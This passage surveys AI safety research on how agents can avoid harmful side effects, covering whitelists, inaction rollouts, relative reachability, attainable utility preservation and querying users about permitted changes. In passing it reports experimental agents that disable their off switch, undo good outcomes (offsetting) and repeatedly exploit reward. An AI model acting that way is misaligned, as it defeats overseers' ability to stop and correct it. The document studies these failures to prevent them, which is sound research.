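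Suppose watching again raises the average mark by 4 and lower attendance lowers the average by 6, so the total effect is a loss of 2 marks. To isolate the effect through attendance, we imagine that the lecture is not online but attendance is what it would have been if it were. The average mark then falls by 6. Carey and colleagues write the test result $T$ in this imagined case as $T_{A_l}$, where $A_l$ is the attendance that would follow from putting the lecture online, $l$.

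Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, train agents on a quantity of this type. The designer marks part of the world as delicate, meaning that it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy for a motivated agent to do harm by manipulating it. People's political beliefs are one of their examples. The agent then chooses its action $a$ to maximise

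$$\mathcal{U}(a,\; Z_{\bar a}),$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the total reward and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the condition the delicate part $Z$ would be in if the agent had taken a default action $\bar a$ instead. The agent gets credit for what it achieves by other routes, but none for what it achieves by changing $Z$.

In the simplest test by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10. A person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10 points. When the researchers marked the person's position as delicate and fixed it at "on the path" in the calculation, the short path appeared blocked whatever the agent did, so the agent took the long one. If the person ended up in the river by accident, the agent took the short path instead.

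The method derives from earlier work by Taylor on agents that pursue a quantity while ignoring their influence through some channel. *Human Control* (2023) describes a related proposal by Taylor, in which an agent prepares for a possible shutdown instruction without trying to influence whether one comes. The paper classifies this proposal as a special case of a path-specific objective.

For the bench-clearing robot, however, the method changes nothing. The robot is rewarded for clearing the bench, whatever happens to the vase. Marking the vase as delicate means calculating the reward as if the vase stayed whole, which gives the same reward, so the robot still puts the vase on the crusher belt. According to a result in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent intends an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision through that outcome to its reward. No such path runs through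 the breaking of the vase, so the vase breaks without the robot intending it.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Their second experiment, a simulated recommendation system, lacked this property because users became more interested in whatever topics the system showed them. The path-specific objective slowed this drift in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. It did not stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some.

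*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) rejects the assumption that accidental effects are generally more innocent than intended ones, and defines influence broadly enough to include them. This broader definition is right at least for vases, because most of the damage in Turner's gridworlds was also accidental.

The method is more useful against the robot that opens the window. That robot gains when the vase falls, because this frees the shelf. If the designer marks the vase's position and condition as delicate and calculates the reward as though the vase were still on the shelf, opening the window earns nothing extra. The designer doesn't need to know that draughts can topple vases, because the calculation ignores any reward gained through a change to the vase, whatever caused the change. A path-specific objective could close part of the loophole that Krakovna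 described. But the designer has to name the vase in advance, and the whitelist's main advantage was that nobody had to name everything worth protecting.

The designer must also supply a causal graph, a diagram of which things influence which. Farquhar and colleagues consider this difficult in real settings, where it is unclear how to divide up the world. Except for effects within a single time step, no experiment can measure the quantity the agent is supposed to maximise. This quantity combines the results of one action with the delicate state that would have followed from another, and nobody can take both actions in the same situation. A simulator can run both, but other approximations rest on assumptions that may be wrong.

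*MONA* (2025) applies the same analysis of causal paths to a different training method, which rewards an agent only for its current step and adds a score for how much an overseer approves of the action. The paper proves that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. In the conveyor belt example, the robot gains nothing at step 1 from anything that happens at step 4, and the breakage itself doesn't deter it. Only the overseer's score at step 1 can deter it, so the overseer has to know that the belt leads to a crusher.

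## Can the agent find delayed harm by simulating what follows?

An action that will break a vase three steps later can be penalised in time only if the agent predicts the breakage when it acts. Krakovna and colleagues do this with inaction rollouts, which are simulations of what follows from a state if the agent does nothing more. At every step the agent runs two rollouts, one that begins with its chosen action and one that begins with the no-op, and is penalised for the difference between them.

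In the crusher belt example, only the first simulation ends in shards, so the robot is penalised for them at step 1. From step 2 onwards it stands still, so its two simulations are identical and it gets no further penalty. The robot doesn't need to see the shards, so the penalty works even if the crusher is in another building.

### A whitelist of outcomes

Krakovna and colleagues combined rollouts with a measure that has no list, but a whitelist can use them too. Let $P_i^{\text{act}}(a,b)$ be the probability that object $i$ changes from kind $a$ to kind $b$ if the agent takes its action and then does nothing. Let $P_i^{\text{no-op}}(a,b)$ be the same probability if the agent skips the action as well. One way to write the penalty for the action is

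$$\text{penalty} = \sum_i \sum_{(a,b)\,\notin\,W} \max\big(P_i^{\text{act}}(a,b) - P_i^{\text{no-op}}(a,b),\; 0\big).$$

With "vase to glazed vase" on the factory's list, the belts come out as follows:

| Where the belt leads | What the action adds | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A crusher | vase to shards, always | 1 |
| The glazing room | vase to glazed vase, always | 0 |
| A person who catches 19 vases in 20 | vase to shards, 1 time in 20 | 0.05 |
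| The same belt while that person is at lunch | vase to shards, always | 1 |

The original whitelist had to treat all four rows the same. Here the penalty varies with the expected damage, so the designer doesn't have to write a condition about lunch breaks. A household robot would still be penalised for sending the family's vase to the kiln, because its whitelist would not include glazing.

Using probabilities also avoids penalising the robot for other people's accidents. Suppose a visitor knocks over the vase one time in ten. If the robot breaks it, the penalty is $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$, which is slightly too low. If the visitor breaks it, the robot gets no penalty, because its own action did not make the breakage more likely, so it gains nothing by keeping visitors out. The penalty is much too low when the object was likely to break anyway. If a vase has a 95% chance of falling off its shelf,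 the robot's penalty for smashing it is only 0.05.

How far ahead the simulation looks matters as well. An earlier version by Turner and others compared the two futures at a single later moment, which misses anything that breaks after that moment. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every future step but give later steps less weight, multiplying the weight by a number $\gamma$ below 1 for each step of delay. If a vase breaks $K$ steps after the action and stays broken, the weights add up to

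$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=K}^{\infty}\gamma^k = \gamma^K.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, a vase that breaks after ten steps counts for 0.90, but one that breaks after 500 steps counts for less than 0.01. A robot that could choose between belts would therefore get the smallest penalty by picking the slowest. The whitelist formula above has no such discount, but the simulation has to stop somewhere, and the agent receives no penalty for damage after that point.

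### The vase that the robot means to catch

Rollouts can penalise an agent for harm that the rest of its plan would prevent, whereas Turner's rule does not. One example is the robot that pushes a vase off a table and catches it. In the rollout after the push, the robot does nothing more and the vase hits the floor, so the robot receives a penalty of 1. Catching the vase a moment later does not remove the penalty. Turner's rule gives no penalty, because it counts only effects that also happen when the agent carries out its full plan.

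Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans make the general complaint in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) that if an agent jumps, a rollout that simulates inaction afterwards leaves out the landing. A walking robot has this problem at nearly every step, since it would fall if it froze with one foot in the air. The three researchers suggest simulating the agent's current policy (how it currently chooses actions) instead of inaction. The penalty for the same push would then depend on what the agent has so far learned to do next.

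But the possibility that somebody will switch the agent off is a good reason to simulate inaction. Turner's list of requirements from September 2018 includes a penalty for plans that would have a high impact if the agent stopped halfway. He asks whether juggling bombs should count as low impact if the juggler is skilled. His rule for clinginess would not penalise a skilled juggler, whereas a penalty based on rollouts would include the explosion as soon as a bomb leaves the juggler's hand. Rollouts plainly give the better answer for bombs, but they also hinder walking, and a designer who lowers $\beta$ to let the robot walk also reduces the penalty for juggling bombs.

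### Counting lost options

Krakovna and colleagues wanted a measure that could tell harmful changes from harmless ones without a list. Their proposal, relative reachability, charges an agent for states of the world that it can no longer bring about. The reachability $R(x;y)$ of state $y$ from state $x$ is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. In between it is $\gamma_r^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps on the quickest route and $\gamma_r$ is a discount. Setting $\gamma_r = 1$ gives the undiscounted version, in which only the possibility of getting there matters. For a present state $x$ and a baseline $b$, the penalty is the average loss of reachability over all $M$ possible states $y$:

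$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{y} \max\big(R(b;y) - R(x;y),\; 0\big).$$

The paper gives the example of a room with two vases and an agent whose task is to do nothing. The room has four possible states: both vases whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. With both whole, the agent can reach all four. Once it breaks the first vase, it can reach only two, so its penalty in the undiscounted version is 2/4. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 3/4.

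Relative reachability was meant to improve on a cruder measure, unreachability, which gives the full penalty of 1 once the agent cannot return to the baseline, whether it has broken one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability does distinguish these cases, but not by much. However many vases the room holds, each broken vase halves the number of reachable states, so the penalty for breaking $k$ of them is $1 - 2^{-k}$. The penalty for breaking a hundred vases is therefore less than twice the penalty for breaking one, whereas a whitelist would make it a hundred times as large.

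Relative reachability can, however, distinguish the two belts that the original whitelist could not. Suppose a vase can be raw, glazed or in shards. The agent can reach all three conditions from raw, two from glazed, because a glazed vase can still break, and only one from shards. Glazing a raw vase therefore incurs a penalty of 1/3, and crushing it incurs 2/3, before multiplying by $\beta$. If each robot earns 10 points for using its belt, a $\beta$ of 20 leaves the glazing robot about 3 points ahead and the crushing robot about 3 points behind. This works without telling either robot which outcome the factory wants. The same penalty also deters the robot from crushing misshapen vases in the factory that reuses its clay, unless the reward for crushing them is higher.

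### Three tests on conveyor belts and boxes

In 2019 Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and measure in three small gridworlds. Each agent learned by Q-learning with a table of values over 10,000 practice runs, and the results are averages over 20 repetitions. A score hidden from the agent was 1 for the behaviour the designer wanted and 0 for the undesired behaviour.

The first gridworld is a sushi restaurant, where a belt carries a dish to a hungry person. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. In the second, a vase is on a belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off, and the test is whether it then puts it back. In the third, a box is in the way of the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets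 stuck, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable.

These are the scores for relative reachability in its discounted version:

| Test | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction since the start | Inaction for the last step, with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Rescued vase | 0.98 | near 1 | 0 | near 1 |
| Box | 0 | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |

Only the box test shows the penalty preventing damage that an ordinary agent would do. In the other two, the agent without a penalty already behaves well most of the time, and the zeros come from harm that the penalty introduced. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent takes the person's sushi away. With inaction since the start as the baseline, it rescues the vase, collects its 50 points, and then undoes the rescue (offsetting) by putting the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would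 have broken if the agent had never acted.

The rescued vase test is the closest of these tests to Krakovna's objection. When the agent considers putting the vase back, the vase breaks in only one of the two rollouts, and the method penalises the agent at that moment. This is a weak test of the method, though, because the agent has nothing to gain from putting the vase back.

Krakovna and colleagues also gave the method advantages that a designer outside a gridworld would lack. They tried eight values of $\beta$, from 0.1 to 300, and kept whichever gave the best hidden score. They used a perfect model of the environment to get the result of every no-op. The exact version of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which they say is intractable in anything more complex than a gridworld.

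Small worlds can mislead in other ways. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Krakovna recalled that the agent in the first version of the vase test kept taking the vase off the belt and putting it back to collect more reward. She fixed this by arranging the grid so that the agent could never catch up with a vase it had put back, which she called a bit of a hack.

### Does a directed list avoid offsetting?

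In the vase test, offsetting depended on how the measure treated improvements. Under the inaction baseline, every measure that penalised differences in either direction led the agent to put the vase back. The undiscounted measures that penalised only losses did not. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so these measures gave it no penalty and the agent had nothing to offset.

A whitelist whose entries have directions belongs with the measures that count only losses, as long as it compares the changes in each future. If the robot rescues the vase, the future without the robot contains "vase to shards" and the future with the robot contains no change. The robot prevented a transition and caused none, so the $\max$ in the formula gives a penalty of 0.

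A designer could easily lose this advantage by comparing the final objects instead. The vase is whole but would be in shards if the robot had not acted, so the difference counts as a change from shards to vase. The robot is penalised for the rescue unless the whitelist includes that change.

The escape is also incomplete, because rescuing the vase has consequences. Suppose a woman picks flowers to put in the rescued vase. "Growing flower to cut flower" happens only because the vase survived, and the robot is penalised for it if it is not on the list. With inaction since the start as the baseline, the robot can avoid that penalty by breaking the vase before she picks the flowers, and the shards may add no penalty because the vase would have broken anyway. With rollouts at each step, the robot is penalised for the predicted flowers when it rescues the vase and cannot reverse that penalty by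 breaking the vase later, so the penalty discourages the rescue itself.

Penalising only losses can also fail to stop an agent from disabling its off switch. Krakovna and colleagues ran a fourth test in which the switch would end the run before the agent reached its goal unless the agent disabled it. Under the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch with every version of relative reachability and attainable utility that penalised only losses, but not with the versions that penalised every difference. Staying switched on adds to what an agent can do, so a measure of losses does not penalise it. A whitelist could still penalise the change from "working switch" to "disabled switch", but only if somebody had put both kinds in the object scheme.

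### When undoing an effect is right

The stepwise baseline removes offsetting, which Krakovna and colleagues at first counted in its favour. Krakovna later changed her mind because an agent sometimes ought to offset its own effects, a point Lindner and colleagues also discuss. For example, an agent must open the front door to go shopping, but if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent ought to close the door behind it.

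With rollouts at each step, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel the penalty. A measure that penalises every difference penalises the agent again for closing the door. A directed whitelist lets it close the door without penalty, but closing takes time, so the agent will probably leave it open. Turner's rule gives the right incentive here because it penalises the agent only if the vase breaks under its full plan, and closing the door prevents that.

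Lindner and colleagues distinguish wanted from unwanted offsetting by how the changed state relates to the task. Opening the door is a means to the task, so the agent should be free to close it again. The agent should not undo the vase's survival after taking it off the belt, because that survival is a consequence of the task.

In the interview, Krakovna said she now preferred a baseline closer to inaction since the start, with a better reward function to prevent the unwanted offsetting. If the agent earned points for every step on which the vase was whole, it would not put the vase back. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, doubted this was feasible, because the reward function for finding a cancer cure would have to list as many good results as the whitelist would. Krakovna agreed that this would be difficult and said she did not have a good answer.

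Lindner and colleagues point out three more problems. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also make it ignore other damage it causes while doing that work. Many tasks have no clear moment of completion. An agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off.

Lindner and colleagues suggest drawing a causal graph of the environment to find everything that follows from the goal state. The agent may not interfere with those effects but may offset any others. This is close to the rule about follow-on effects that Taylor and colleagues proposed, and both require someone to supply the graph. Lindner and colleagues leave the problem open for tasks without a distinct goal state.

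### A car cannot safely do nothing

Every rollout assumes that doing nothing is a sensible reference, but a car on a winding road crashes if its driver does nothing. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, point out that an agent which compares its actions with inaction at the last step may conclude that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive choice. Lindner and colleagues add that comparing with inaction from the start does not help if the agent took over from a human driver while the car was moving.

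With a whitelist, the result depends on whether the same effect at a different time counts as a different effect. Suppose the car would leave the road in two seconds if the agent let go of the wheel now, and in three seconds if it steered once more and then let go. If timing matters, as it does in Turner's definition, each turn of the wheel incurs the full penalty for "car to wreck". A careful driver incurs penalties for hundreds of crashes that never happen, while an agent that lets go at the outset incurs none. If timing doesn't matter, both futures contain a wreck, so the difference is zero and the agent could drive into a tree without penalty.

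A designer could replace inaction with a safe default such as "brake gently and pull over". Lindner and colleagues say that writing such a policy from expert knowledge takes a lot of time and isn't always possible, and they consider it an open problem for tasks that need continuous control. Standing still is usually a fair reference for a robot beside a conveyor belt, but it becomes a problem when the robot is holding something up.

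Lindner and colleagues also describe a difficulty that gets worse as the simulator improves. In a chaotic world, any movement changes the weather a little, and after enough time the future with the action has almost nothing in common with the future without it. An agent that could predict all of this would be penalised heavily for every action and would do best to stay still. They favour comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two exact histories, an idea from earlier work. Under the whitelist formula above, if a step to the left changes which glasses people will drop next year but leaves each glass just as likely to break, the differences cancel, whereas they remain if the step makes a hurricane more likely.

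### Penalties without a list

If an agent could learn from experience which changes matter, it might need neither a list nor a simulator. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner developed after the whitelist, is the best-known attempt. The designer picks a set $\mathcal{R}$ of auxiliary reward functions, which need have nothing to do with the task, and penalises the agent for changing how well it could pursue them. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* gives the penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ as

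$$\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{R_i \in \mathcal{R}} \big|\,Q_i^*(s,a) - Q_i^*(s,\varnothing)\,\big|.$$

Here $Q_i^*(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could get under reward function $R_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then acted optimally, $\varnothing$ is the no-op, and $\lambda$ has the same role as $\beta$. Breaking equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, so it incurs a large penalty under almost any choice of $\mathcal{R}$. The designer hopes that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue these goals will also preserve its ability to do what the designer wanted.

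The paper tested this in SafeLife, an environment that Wainwright and Eckersley built on Conway's Game of Life. In that game, each square of a grid is alive or dead. A dead square with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living one with fewer than two or more than three dies. The agent walks around the grid and earns points for creating patterns in some places or removing them in others. Nearby green patterns don't affect its reward, but they are often fragile, and the agent can disturb a moving pattern just by approaching it. The side effect score measures how far the green squares end up from where they would have been without the agent.

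Turner and his co-authors used a single auxiliary reward function, and no person chose what it should measure. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number. That number became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent another million steps learning how each action affects the amount of it that it could earn, and only then began to learn the task. Compared with an agent that received no penalty but learned by the same algorithm, it did as follows:

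| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green squares | 28% | higher |
| Create patterns, more green squares | 63% | lower |
| Create patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about the same |

The researchers were surprised that one meaningless reward function could reduce side effects this much. They suspect that destroying things makes most goals harder to achieve, so measuring almost any goal will reveal the damage. But they could not explain why using four or eight functions gave worse results. A much simpler penalty, applied to every square that differed from its starting condition, protected green squares better than theirs in two of the tasks, though the agent earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the simpler penalty failed, and the agent usually earned no reward.

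Attainable utility preservation needs no object scheme and no written causal knowledge, but in this form it misses the delayed harm in the conveyor belt example. When the robot puts the vase on the belt, it could still take the vase off a step later, so $Q_i^*$ hardly changes and the penalty is small. At the next step the robot does nothing, so its action is $\varnothing$, the two terms in the formula are equal, and the penalty is zero. It remains zero until the crusher breaks the vase. The harm is missed because $Q_i^*$ is calculated as if the agent will do its best for each auxiliary goal from now on, which the robot will not do. Krakovna and colleagues close this gap by adding inaction rollouts to the measure, but the agent then needs a simulator again.

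The paper mentions other limits. Some environments lack a no-op action, and an agent may have distant effects that do not change what it can achieve itself. The penalty also affects only what the agent eventually learns to do, so the agent can still make damaging mistakes during training.

These measures still require judgements about what people value. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and pays a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. The system prefers a reaction that releases a little poison to one that releases a lot of oxygen. No value of $\lambda$ corrects this, because the penalty treats a kilogram of either as the same impact. In the 2021 interview, Krakovna said that a measure which ignored human preferences would probably not be useful. She expected preferences to enter through the features that describe the state, and perhaps through the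 weights on different future tasks. A whitelist contains the same kind of judgement in a form that a person can read and correct.

### Does a capable agent already have the simulator?

Rollouts need a model of what each action leads to. If capable agents have to learn such a model anyway to do their work, the designer might not have to build a separate simulator. Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent which reliably achieves a wide enough range of long, multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment, however it was trained.

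The proof extracts the predictions from the agent's choices. Suppose a door sometimes sticks when a robot pushes it. A tester tells the robot to push the door 100 times and lets it choose whether success means the door sticks at most 20 times or more than 20 times. The robot has to commit to one option with its first move. If it is good at achieving goals, its choice reveals which result is more likely. The tester can then narrow down the probability that the door sticks by repeating the test with numbers other than 20.

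For a transition with true probability $P$, the error in the extracted estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where $n$ is the greatest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle and $\delta$ is how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible. With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, a door that sticks half the time gives an error of at most 0.075. For a transition that happens one time in a hundred, the bound is 0.015. The estimate could then be zero, which means that the agent may be this capable without knowing that the transition ever happens. Richens and colleagues note that agents need not learn rare transitions, and many side effects are rare. They also prove that an agent which pursues only immediate results need not have learned any model at all.

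Their theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the world. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes that assumption and covers agents that choose partly at random, although the model one can extract from such agents is less accurate. Both papers assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which matters more for side effects. This assumption fails in a room with a breakable vase, because no sequence of actions turns shards back into the vase. The guarantee therefore doesn't extend to worlds with irreversible damage, the kind of damage an impact measure most needs to predict.

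Richens and Everitt prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that an agent which adapts well to many changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. Their theorems cover tasks such as classification, where the agent's decision does not alter the environment that determines its score, so they do not apply to a robot that puts vases on belts.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) is about which kind of causal knowledge an agent needs to perform well. If an agent does well on average over a suitable set of prediction tasks, one can recover roughly what would happen under each action, but one cannot in general recover what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. The first kind of knowledge is enough for rollouts that compare probabilities, but the agent needs the second to decide whether this visitor,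 on this visit, would have knocked over the vase without the robot's help.

Nayebi also observes that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must track distinctions its goals never test. A robot that earns points only for moving boxes can do its job very well without knowing what happens when a vase falls. Designers of predictive models also leave out detail on purpose. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that a model should capture the properties relevant to its purpose and need not reproduce every detail. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) likewise treats language models as partial models of the world. A model built for one task is therefore likely to leave out that task's side effects.

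Broad training should narrow this gap. A household robot that washes vases, fills them and moves them between rooms will have pursued many goals that require unbroken vases, and it can use what it learned when its task is to carry a box. Richens and colleagues suggest that designers extract the agent's model and use it for safety. They note that the model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable. Using the model this way would weaken the incentive Krakovna feared, since the penalty would rely on the same knowledge as the agent's plans.

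The evidence so far that this works in practice comes from small cases. Richens and colleagues recovered a model from agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The model's average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though each agent failed completely at some goals. Models of realistic scenes are less dependable. The video generators that Lu and colleagues tested tended to freeze whatever the camera couldn't see, so a rollout from such a model would show a vase still whole after it had passed out of view on its way to the crusher.

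## Can the agent ask people which changes are allowed?

A simulator can predict that a vase will break, but not whether anybody wanted it whole. In the factory that reuses its clay, the workers know which vases to keep, and the robot could ask them. Turner suggested that when a transition's absence from the list blocks many rewarding plans, the agent could ask for permission to add it. The kitchen robot with no entry for eggs would then ask its owner instead of doing nothing. In the comments on Turner's follow-up post, *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, Krakovna worried that a whitelist would keep an agent from finding useful new solutions, and she thought that letting the agent ask was an improvement.

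People would not want an agent to ask them about every change. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) worked out how an agent can find the few questions worth asking.

### Free, locked and unknown features

Zhang and colleagues describe the world by its features, such as the robot's location, the cleanliness of a carpet and the position of a box. The robot sorts them into three groups:

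- Free features are ones the robot knows it may change.
- Locked features are ones it knows it must never change.
- Unknown features are ones the user has not mentioned. The robot treats them as locked until the user says otherwise.

In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch in a building. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet and dirties it. Another route goes past some boxes and through a closed inner door, and the robot can shorten it by moving one of two boxes. A box may hold something fragile, and only the user knows what is inside.

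To find the best plan that changes nothing locked or unknown, the robot solves a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Let $x(s,a)$ be the number of times the robot expects to be in state $s$ and take action $a$, with later visits counting for less according to a discount $\gamma$. The robot chooses these numbers, none of them negative, to maximise its total reward

$$\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

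under two conditions:

$$\sum_{a'} x(s',a') = \mathbf{1}[s'=s_0] + \gamma \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,T(s' \mid s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s',$$

$$x(s,a) = 0 \quad \text{for every } s \text{ in which a locked or unknown feature has changed.}$$

The first condition keeps the plan physically possible. The robot can be in state $s'$ only if it started there or got there from another state, and $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$. The second condition is the safety rule, which has no $\beta$, so the plan must satisfy it however large the reward for breaking it.

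### Which questions are worth asking

The building also has a third box and an outer door. The robot never needs to ask about them, because the best plan would not change either one, whatever the user said about everything else. Zhang and colleagues call a feature relevant if the best plan would change it under at least one possible set of answers.

The robot finds the relevant features by planning repeatedly. It first plans as though it may change everything, and this plan crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant. It then locks the carpet and plans again. The new plan moves the first box and opens the inner door, so those two are also relevant. The robot keeps locking combinations of the features found so far and planning again until no new ones turn up. In this building it finds four relevant features, which could be locked in 16 combinations, but it has to plan for only five of them.

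If the user will answer only one query, about at most $k$ features, the robot has to choose among the relevant ones. Let $q$ be the set it asks about, $C$ the set the user would allow, and $V(F)$ the value of the best plan that changes nothing outside $F$ except free features. The maximum regret of a query is the most the robot could lose by not having asked a better one:

$$\text{MR}(q) = \max_{q',\,C} \big[\, V(q' \cap C) - V(q \cap C) \,\big],$$

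where $q'$ is any other set of $k$ features. The robot asks the query with the smallest maximum regret.

To put figures on the building, suppose a long way round that changes nothing takes 20 steps. Crossing the carpet takes 8. Opening the inner door takes 16 if the robot walks round the boxes, 12 if it moves the first box and 13 if it moves the second. With $k = 2$, the possible queries compare as follows:

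| The robot asks about | Worst case: the user would have allowed | Steps lost |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | first box and door | 16 − 12 = 4 |
| Carpet and either box | first box and door | 20 − 12 = 8 |
| Door and either box | carpet | 20 − 8 = 12 |
| Both boxes | carpet | 20 − 8 = 12 |

The robot should ask about the carpet and the door. Because it plans for the worst case, it doesn't need to estimate how likely the user is to say yes.

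Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 random layouts of a six-by-six grid with ten carpets. The robot lost no reward by crossing carpeted squares, and the left and top edges never had carpets, so it always had a safe route. The method always found a query with the smallest possible regret. A greedy method, which keeps adding whichever carpet reduces the worst-case loss most, often did as well for small queries. Even a random choice was good for queries that covered nearly every carpet. The new method had its largest advantage when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets.

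### When the robot has no safe plan

The 2018 method starts from a plan that is already safe and looks for a better one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers a robot that has no such plan. It asks about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists, in which case it stops and tells the user. It knows how likely each feature is to be free, and it tries to ask as few questions as possible on average.

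Their worked example has two routes that share one feature. In the building, this could happen if the user has forbidden the carpet, so the robot must open the inner door and move one of the two boxes. The door is free with probability 0.5 and each box with probability 0.6.

Suppose the robot asks about the door first. Half the time the answer is no, and it can give up at once because both routes need the door. Otherwise it asks about one box and, if the user refuses that, about the other. The average number of questions is

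$$1 + 0.5 \times (1 + 0.4) = 1.7.$$

An obvious heuristic is to take the plan most likely to be safe and ask first about the part of it most likely to get a yes, which is a box. If the user allows the box, the robot asks about the door, and two questions settle the matter. If the user refuses, it asks about the other box. A second refusal ends the search after two questions, while a yes means a third question, about the door. The average is then

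$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times (0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 3) = 2.24.$$

Zhang and colleagues therefore score each question by its progress towards both possible endings. The robot has a safe plan once it knows that two conditions hold: the door is free, and at least one box is free. It can give up once both routes are blocked. A yes about the door meets one of the two conditions and a no blocks both routes, so the door scores $0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{2} = 0.75$. A box scores $0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.5$.

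Asking about the shared feature first is not always best. If the door is free with probability 0.9 and each box with probability 0.1, the user will probably refuse both boxes. Starting with a box then takes 2.09 questions on average, compared with 2.71 for starting with the door. The simple score gets this case wrong, but a slower score that estimates how many questions will remain after each answer gets it right.

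One set of tests used grids with five walls and 10 to 14 carpets, with 200 random layouts for each setting. Using either score to choose its questions, the agent asked nearly as few as the exact optimum. Computing that optimum took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets. In a ten-by-ten grid with 40 carpets, the optimum was infeasible to compute, and the agent asked the fewest questions when it used the slower score, compared with the other methods tested.

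### How asking compares with a whitelist

In the comments on Turner's first post, Krakovna asked what advantages whitelisting had over the 2018 method, which also gives the agent a list of what it may change. Turner agreed that a guarantee of obedience was good to have. His main objection was that the method requires somebody to write out every feature in advance, whereas a whitelisting agent works out for itself what has changed, provided it can divide the world into objects. He asked how an agent outside a toy world would decide whether a door counts as open if it is unlocked but closed, or ajar.

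He also pointed out that an agent can trade a penalty against reward, whereas Zhang's robot would do "literally anything" to prevent an unknown effect and cannot act if every plan has one. The 2020 paper confirms that the robot stops in that situation. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) similarly criticises the approach as unsuitable for an agent that should finish its task while keeping unavoidable damage low.

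Turner also doubted that the method could handle chance. The linear program does allow for it, but requires the expected time in unsafe states to be zero, so a robot with a one-in-a-million risk of bumping a vase on every route would have no permitted plan. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues mentioned capping that expected time instead.

One complaint is that the method needs a complete model of the world, but Turner admitted that his own counterfactual rule needs a reasonably accurate one. A robot could also combine asking with penalising, by asking where permission would help most and incurring a penalty for any unlisted change that it still has to make.

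### The vase on the belt

Zhang's method prevents the vase from being broken on the crusher belt. If the vase's condition is locked or unknown, every state that contains the shards is forbidden. Once the vase is on the belt, the transition probabilities lead to such a state unless the robot removes it, so a plan that leaves it there breaks the safety rule. The rule allows no visits to a forbidden state at any point in the plan's time span, so a delay before the breakage makes no difference within that span.

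The agent can foresee the breakage because Zhang and colleagues assume that it "knows the complete MDP model", which means that it knows the probability of every result of every action. The designer has therefore already provided the causal information that Krakovna thought hard to supply, and the agent asks only which changes the user minds.

The factory belt also shows that dividing features into free and locked ignores the direction of a change. If "condition of the vase" is one feature with the values raw, glazed and shards, the user has to free it so that the robot can do its job, but the robot may then crush the vase as well. A whitelist avoids this because each entry allows a change in only one direction. The designer could also avoid it by using two features, "glazed" and "broken", and freeing only the first. Zhang and colleagues mention permissions that depend on a feature's value,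 or on the values of other features, such as letting the robot open a door if it closes it again before it finishes. With such permissions, the number of plans to compute can grow, in the worst case, to the number of possible states.

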